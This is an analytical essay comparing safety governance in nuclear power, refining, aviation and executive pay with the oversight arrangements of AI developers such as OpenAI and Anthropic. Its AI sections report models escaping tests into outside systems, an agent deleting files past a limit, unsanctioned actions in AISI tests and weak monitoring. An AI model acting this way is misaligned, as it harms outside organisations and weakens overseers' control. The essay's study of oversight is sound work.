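INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant against standards that the industry helped write. The inspectors look at both the plant's equipment and how well people run it. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the rating private.

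Claims Journal reported in 2010 that chief executives had to attend a meeting about these evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants had to answer for them in front of their peers. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors, and "less so" about two of its coal-fired units. His comment is unusually direct evidence of what one executive attended to. But a reactor accident could cost his company far more than a breakdown at a coal plant, so he had reason to follow the reactors more closely even without INPO.

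The utilities accepted this scrutiny partly because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gives this as the motive for their commitment to INPO. The law strengthened that motive by making reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Devanney, a critic of the regulator, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A poor INPO rating is embarrassing, and it also costs a utility money because the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

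#### INPO or the regulator?

Between 1980 and 1995 the nuclear industry cut unplanned automatic shutdowns by almost 90 per cent, according to figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Protective systems shut a reactor down when a condition such as pressure moves outside its limits. The number of these shutdowns is therefore a closer measure of process safety than Alcoa's injury rate, although most of them come nowhere near a meltdown.

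In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees credits much of the industry's transformation to this kind of self-regulation. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. However, the model's results depend on its assumptions, and every utility joined INPO so quickly that researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

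The regulator also changed after Three Mile Island, inspecting plants more often and demanding more detailed reports of abnormal events. David and colleagues describe how its closer monitoring led in the late 1980s to shutdowns lasting years at several plants it considered unsafe. Those plants' owners had belonged to INPO for most of the decade, so pressure from their peers had clearly not been enough. The chief executives may also have taken INPO's private criticism more seriously because they knew the regulator could close a plant.

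Utilities had a financial reason to improve too. INPO's Jeff Place told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* attributes later efficiency gains to the sale of plants to private companies, but those sales began only in 1999, so they can't explain the improvement up to 1995.

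INPO probably contributed most where a plant met the legal minimum but was badly run. A regulator needs a violation before it can punish anyone, but experienced operators can tell a chief executive that another utility does the same job better. It is unknown how much of the 90 per cent this explains. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the utilities' own staff "the bulk of the credit".

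The arrangement may be hard to copy. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by showing their weaknesses to one another. Companies that compete directly would be giving their rivals useful information.

### Measures taken before an accident

INPO's inspectors visit only from time to time. After Texas City, the oil and chemical industries developed leading indicators so that managers could track safety between inspections. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an engineers' group, published definitions in 2007. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, built on them in a standard approved on 13 April 2010, a week before the Macondo blowout.

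API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts measures into four tiers:

| Tier | What it counts | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A large escape of flammable liquid | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak of the same liquid | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower fills beyond its safe limit, but nothing escapes | Within the plant |
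| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | The share of safety-critical inspections done on time | Within the plant |

The standard doesn't count slips, trips and falls, so a drop in broken wrists can't hide a rise in leaks. Its lower tiers also give managers more frequent signals. A refinery might go ten years without a Tier 1 release but overfill a tower every few months, and each overfill gives managers a reason to look for the cause. At the company with the office agent, the deleted files would count as a Tier 3 event because the agent got past a limit in testing without harming a customer.

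API requires companies to have Tier 4 measures but lets them choose which ones. Keim, testifying for API, gave examples such as overdue safety actions, completed training and emergency drills. A company can look good by choosing tasks that it already finishes on time. It can also choose a useful measure and then ignore the result. Texas City's managers had the completion rate for process safety tasks, which we would now call a Tier 4 measure, and did little as the rate fell.

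#### Do the indicators predict disasters?

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) wrote that an effective set of indicators "provides predictive signals" of deteriorating systems. But CCPS's training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test each Tier 3 and Tier 4 measure for its "leading value", which implies that being in a lower tier doesn't by itself make a measure predictive.

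A company can test whether late inspections predict small leaks, because it has enough of both. Disasters are too rare for the same test. Even a company with ten refineries might have only one disaster in ten years, and that would not be enough to show which of forty indicators predict disasters. Researchers could combine many companies' records, but the lower tiers are for internal use, so outsiders rarely see those figures.

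A measure that predicts small leaks might not predict an explosion, because the two can have different causes. The indicators are better evidence of whether safeguards work. If a fifth of the alarms fail their tests, managers know that the plant has less protection than they thought, even if nobody can calculate the chance of an accident.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Only the people involved may know about a misunderstanding in a cockpit, whereas instruments can record an overfilled tower. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their airline, but there was no system for passing the warning to others (NASA, 2021).

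America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason to be wary of it, because the agency that received reports of their mistakes could also punish them. Several earlier reporting systems had failed, according to Boldmethod, and the FAA asked NASA, which could not discipline pilots, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976.

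A pilot who reports an incident to NASA within ten days gets limited immunity from FAA penalties. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA may not ask who they were. At least two analysts read each report. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. The FAA gives up some chances to punish individuals in return for learning about mistakes it would otherwise never hear of.

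At Alcoa, managers had to report bad news to the person who decided promotions, and two of them hid it. Aviation's reporting system removes much of the motive to hide bad news. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes an increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, a volume that suggests people trust the system. People also report for reasons other than immunity, since about 42 per cent of reports don't involve breaking a rule, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

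Voluntary reports have limits as evidence. Twice as many reports of a hazard may mean that it has become twice as common, or only that more pilots have heard of the programme. Confidentiality also makes it harder to investigate further. It is hard to tell how much the system contributed to making American flying much safer since 1976, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved and no comparable group of airlines went without it. The case for the system rests mainly on the hazards it uncovers. If it had existed in 1974, the United crew's report might have reached TWA in time, though there were only six weeks to pass it on.

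### Bonuses for safety

Pay is the most direct way to change executives' incentives, and companies can add a safety target to a bonus without reorganising anything. Lloyd's Register Foundation found mixed evidence that such targets improve safety.

Many safety bonuses are too small to offset the incentives in the rest of an executive's pay. In large British companies that tied bonuses to preventing deaths, top executives lost an average of £33,600 for each worker who died in 2019–20, less than 1 per cent of their total pay. The part of Nadella's pay that Microsoft ties to security is similarly small compared with the part tied to growth.

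A larger safety bonus makes it more tempting for managers to hide injuries. Suppose a manager loses $5,000 for each reported injury, and auditors discover 5 per cent of those that go unreported. A manager who cares only about money will hide injuries unless the penalty for getting caught is above $100,000. If the company doubles the bonus, it also has to double the penalty or the chance of discovery. Alcoa audited injury records and dismissed the managers it caught, but a company that adds a safety target to its bonus and does neither may reduce reported injuries without reducing actual ones.

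SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* warns that OSHA could regard a cash bonus for low injury counts as discouraging employees from reporting injuries. It suggests rewarding activities such as completing training or reporting a near miss. Employees can game those rewards too, by attending a course without listening or reporting trivial events, but they would no longer lose a bonus for reporting an injury.

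Companies could instead weaken the rewards that compete with safety, an approach supported by Holmström and Milgrom's model. Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at firms that only just met profit forecasts than at other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study says managers may compromise safety*. University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct* reports that companies that gave executives fewer stock options had fewer and less severe workplace violations. Options reward a rise in the share price but don't punish a fall in the same way, so they can encourage risk. However, cautious boards may both grant fewer options and insist on safer workplaces, so the association doesn't prove that changing pay would reduce violations.

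### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below is based on the strength of the evidence that each remedy reduces harm. A company worried mainly about rare disasters should give more weight to the second remedy than the first.

1. **Rapid reports to the chief executive.** Alcoa improved far more than other manufacturers over the same years, and no other remedy here has as clear a comparison. But it was one company, famous because it succeeded, and the evidence covers only common injuries.
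2. **Inspection and comparison by peers.** INPO covered a whole industry, and automatic shutdowns are more relevant to disasters than cuts and falls are. It ranks lower because the regulator was pressing the same plants at the same time.
3. **Confidential reporting to a body that can't punish.** Aviation's system clearly brings in warnings that managers and regulators would otherwise miss. How many accidents it has prevented is much less certain.
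4. **Leading indicators.** They can reveal a broken safeguard before anyone gets hurt, which is reason enough to collect them. Evidence that they predict major accidents is thin, and Texas City shows that managers can watch one fall without acting.
5. **Bonuses for safety results.** Studies of pay are numerous, but the better ones mostly concern the harm done by rewards for profit. Bonuses for low injury counts come last because they can make the figures less reliable, and every other remedy depends on honest figures.

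## Which remedies AI developers have adopted

No leading AI developer has adopted a complete system like SUBSAFE or INPO. Most have made an executive or a committee responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough, and several now let outsiders examine the reasoning. The most frequent of these outsiders is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the participating companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

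The table compares the five developers in late 2026. "Undisclosed" means the information isn't in the company's published safety policies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on policies and statements from 2025, so different people may now hold some of the posts.

| Developer | Who leads safety, and under whom | Board body that can stop a release | Published share of staff or compute | How incidents reach the top | Outside checks |
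|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain (interim), under the vice-president of research and safety | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | No overall share; monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the compute that runs the monitored models | Staff must escalate severe alerts; the route to the committee is undisclosed | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; superior undisclosed | None for most releases; the board and a trust must approve some risk reports | Undisclosed | Quarterly updates to the board on reported breaches of policy, and prompt notice of serious ones | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
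| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg leads one review council; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King lead another | None named; management councils review risks | Undisclosed | Councils review models that reach a risk threshold; otherwise undisclosed | METR's pilot |
| Meta | Undisclosed; senior managers make the decision | None named | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | METR's pilot |
| xAI | A separate "risk owner" for each major danger; no overall head named | None named | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not in METR's pilot |

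### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release. A nonprofit controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. When OpenAI restructured the company in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to their consent. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI confirms that the committee can halt a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit its release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone, not shareholders' financial interests.

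The conditions also affect what the committee learns. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Senior managers must be available to meet the California Attorney General's staff every quarter. An executive who expects questions at these meetings has a reason to find out the answers beforehand, as Alcoa's unit heads did under O'Neill.

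Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. He also said that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the most direct public evidence that a board committee changed an AI developer's decision. But the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long, and a company that accepts a week's delay without complaint might still resist one of three months.

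The committee's weakness is how it gets information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two directors, including Kolter, served only the nonprofit. About a month before the deadline, it had not named the second.

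Kolter's committee could have demanded tighter controls, but only if it had heard about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the earlier escapes by OpenAI's models. On 27 June, the staff handling the suspicious activity linked it to a particular test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

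Anthropic relies more on one executive. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving decisions about models, hearing reports that staff have broken the policy, and overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". The last duty addresses the risk that a company adopts a safety policy without funding it. But the policy does not define "sufficient", so an outsider can't tell whether the officer has fulfilled that duty.

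The policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of research or product work either. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. The Navy's technical authorities, by contrast, aren't responsible for schedule or cost. Employees can bypass the officer by reporting a breach to an executive who isn't the officer's subordinate, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer.

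Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it assesses the dangers of its models and argues that it is right to continue its work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Directors and trustees therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

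However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors already sell similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this requirement. The requirement applies where commercial pressure is most likely to distort the executives' judgement, but the executives write the report, so they have some control over which argument it relies on.

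The Trust's main power works more slowly. It generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Replacing directors can change how a company behaves over several years, but it is a poor way to stop an imminent launch. The Trust has no publicly known case comparable to Kolter's two delays.

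#### Why the promises changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the cautious firm would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

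This is close to the incentive account. Anthropic's leaders have thought about catastrophic risk for years, but that attention was not enough to make them keep an expensive promise on their own. The same policy also uses attention as a remedy. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, shows it to all full-time staff, and grades its own progress. It hopes this will act as a "forcing function" for work that conflicts with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic is trying to keep safety goals in view, much as NASA's countdown to the launch of Node 2 kept a delivery date in front of managers.

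### Review councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind assigns safety oversight to two councils of managers, which it described in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends precautions. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, who works on responsibility, lead the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships.

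Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind tests models for early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a plan, and bodies such as these councils or a wider Google compliance council review and approve it. A council has members from several specialisms, so someone may notice how risks combine. Sharing responsibility can also leave no member feeling personally answerable for a bad decision. The members are managers of the company whose products they review, and there is no well-known case of either council stopping a release.

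Meta's 2025 framework leaves the final judgement to senior decision-makers but does not name them. xAI plans to assign each risk its own owner, so an engineer would at least know whom to contact about hacking, for example. Neither arrangement lets outsiders check whether a warning reached Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

### Did Anthropic's risk report inform its leaders?

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows what executives receive under the company's policy. It is very long, but a summary of about four pages near the front gives the main findings. On the risk from misaligned models, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. The company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

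In October, METR staff reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

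The reason risk is judged to be low matters to a manager as much as the judgment itself. Risk may stay low when the next model arrives if the safeguards are what keep it low, but it could rise with the next training run if it is low only because the present model is not capable enough to do serious harm. An executive who remembers only that risk is low could be falsely reassured, as BP's leaders were by their injury rate.

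The review also suggests that Anthropic's leaders had better information than the public. Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report, and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The executives had those examples when they approved the report, but it isn't known how much of it they read or whether it changed any plan.

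METR's outside review appeared more than two months after the report, too late to affect the approval. When Anthropic's policy calls for a full external review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have such reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but has not promised this.

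An earlier review seems to have had more effect on the document itself. In the spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) also updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

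METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed its thresholds, and under its policy, crossing some of them can make outside review compulsory. The Columbia investigators had wanted to take this kind of decision away from the managers whose programme it would slow down.

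#### What managers learned late

On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

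METR had not found the incident or asked about it. Preparing for an outsider was enough to make employees look at records they had overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute helped more directly by reporting in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

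*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. Like Microsoft's old signing key, the classifiers were a safeguard already in service, and no launch date prompted anyone to check them. A report every few months can catch such lapses, though the company took almost a year to notice this one.

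### What the law requires of managers

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed rules about managers. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who gives independent assurance about it. They can meet this duty partly by assigning the monitoring to a senior executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety would not qualify, so the company would need to assign someone else or comply in another way.

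The code also requires signatories to give these people appropriate staff, money, information and compute. This requirement has the same weakness as Anthropic's policy, because each company decides how much is appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they manage its implementation internally. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and share those concerns and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, but the law sets no deadline for telling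 the chief executive.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have required each developer to put named senior staff in charge of compliance. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts that revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

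Companies have a reason to promise less when a law makes them keep their promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than the company's main safety framework because it largely covers models released to the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that Anthropic had done this first and that its compliance document contained no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Rules for released models would not have covered the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside systems.

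### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began this arrangement with six METR staff in October. According to Akinai's Japanese-language report, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Staff-Level Access* (2026), they have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish.

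Such access could fix a serious weakness in outside testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from the company. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the limits of what the model could do. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can ask for the missing evidence and may hear about a strange result the day it happens.

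In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges noted that the rules for financial auditors would treat some of these ties as conflicts of interest. METR criticized Anthropic in a review a month later, which is some evidence that it can be frank about the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the review at the time but let it appear without redactions. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR's staff can only persuade executives or publish, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on a regulator with legal powers.

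#### Waiting periods and the incumbents

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A fixed wait would reduce the delay that safety work causes. At present, a two-week test may delay everything that depends on the new model by two weeks. During a compulsory 60-day wait, the same test would delay nothing, so even managers who care only about speed would lose little by running it. They would still have to supply staff and compute, and they could use the wait to work on other products instead.

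Amodei's plan needs a law because of the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to change its policy. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* made the same point about a July letter in which more than 1,000 AI workers, and Amodei himself, asked for the option to slow down. It observed that slowing down runs against the companies' business goals while they compete with one another. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's share filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but adopt the other measures only when the whole industry did.

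David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The worry is that established companies want rules newcomers can't afford. If an assessment cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 per cent for a firm with revenue of $50 million. Anthropic had also drafted a bill that, by Mowshowitz's account, would have overridden significant parts of state law, and critics thought the bill made it too hard to block a dangerous model.

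The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Lawmakers can exempt small firms from assessments, as California does by applying SB 53's main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period hurts the company with the strongest model most, because it gives the others time to catch up. A leader would therefore have little reason to use one to protect its position, unless it expected to fall behind. Foreign developers outside the law would also benefit.

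As of early December, none of the three major proposals before Congress had become law. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators would address Gyges's objection about authority, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

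### Conditions that other industries had

The remedies that worked elsewhere depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. The most important is an agreed measure of safety, such as SUBSAFE's weld records or the refineries' shared definition of a serious leak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Even an evaluator with complete access would have to rely on judgement.

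The incidents that the AI Security Institute recorded and those that Anthropic disclosed can't currently be turned into comparable rates. METR (2026) has made a start on a common measure by plotting incidents on two scales, one for how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for how deceptive it was. If all developers counted incidents this way and published how many runs they had checked, a board could compare its company with others.

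AI developers also don't share liability for accidents, as reactor owners do. An AI company whose competitor causes a disaster might face stricter laws and lose public trust, which is probably why other executives demanded an explanation from OpenAI in July. But it might also win the competitor's customers. The SAFE AI Act would hold the developer whose model caused the harm liable, which would give each company a reason to be careful but not to inspect the others.

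AI developers' accident record is very short. Five developers that each operated advanced models for three years would have a combined record of 15 developer-years. If each had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none had happened. The Navy's reactor record was already hundreds of times longer by 2003. AI models also change far faster than the Navy's equipment did, so a clean record with this year's models is weak evidence about the safety of next year's.

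AI developers have an advantage over refineries and space agencies because their near misses leave written records. Anthropic was able to search 481 million records for an event that nobody had noticed at the time, and only the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass needed further review by computer. Companies that ran such searches every month, using a single definition of an incident, could build a record of failed safeguards much faster than the chemical industry did. They would still have to learn whether those failures predict more serious incidents.
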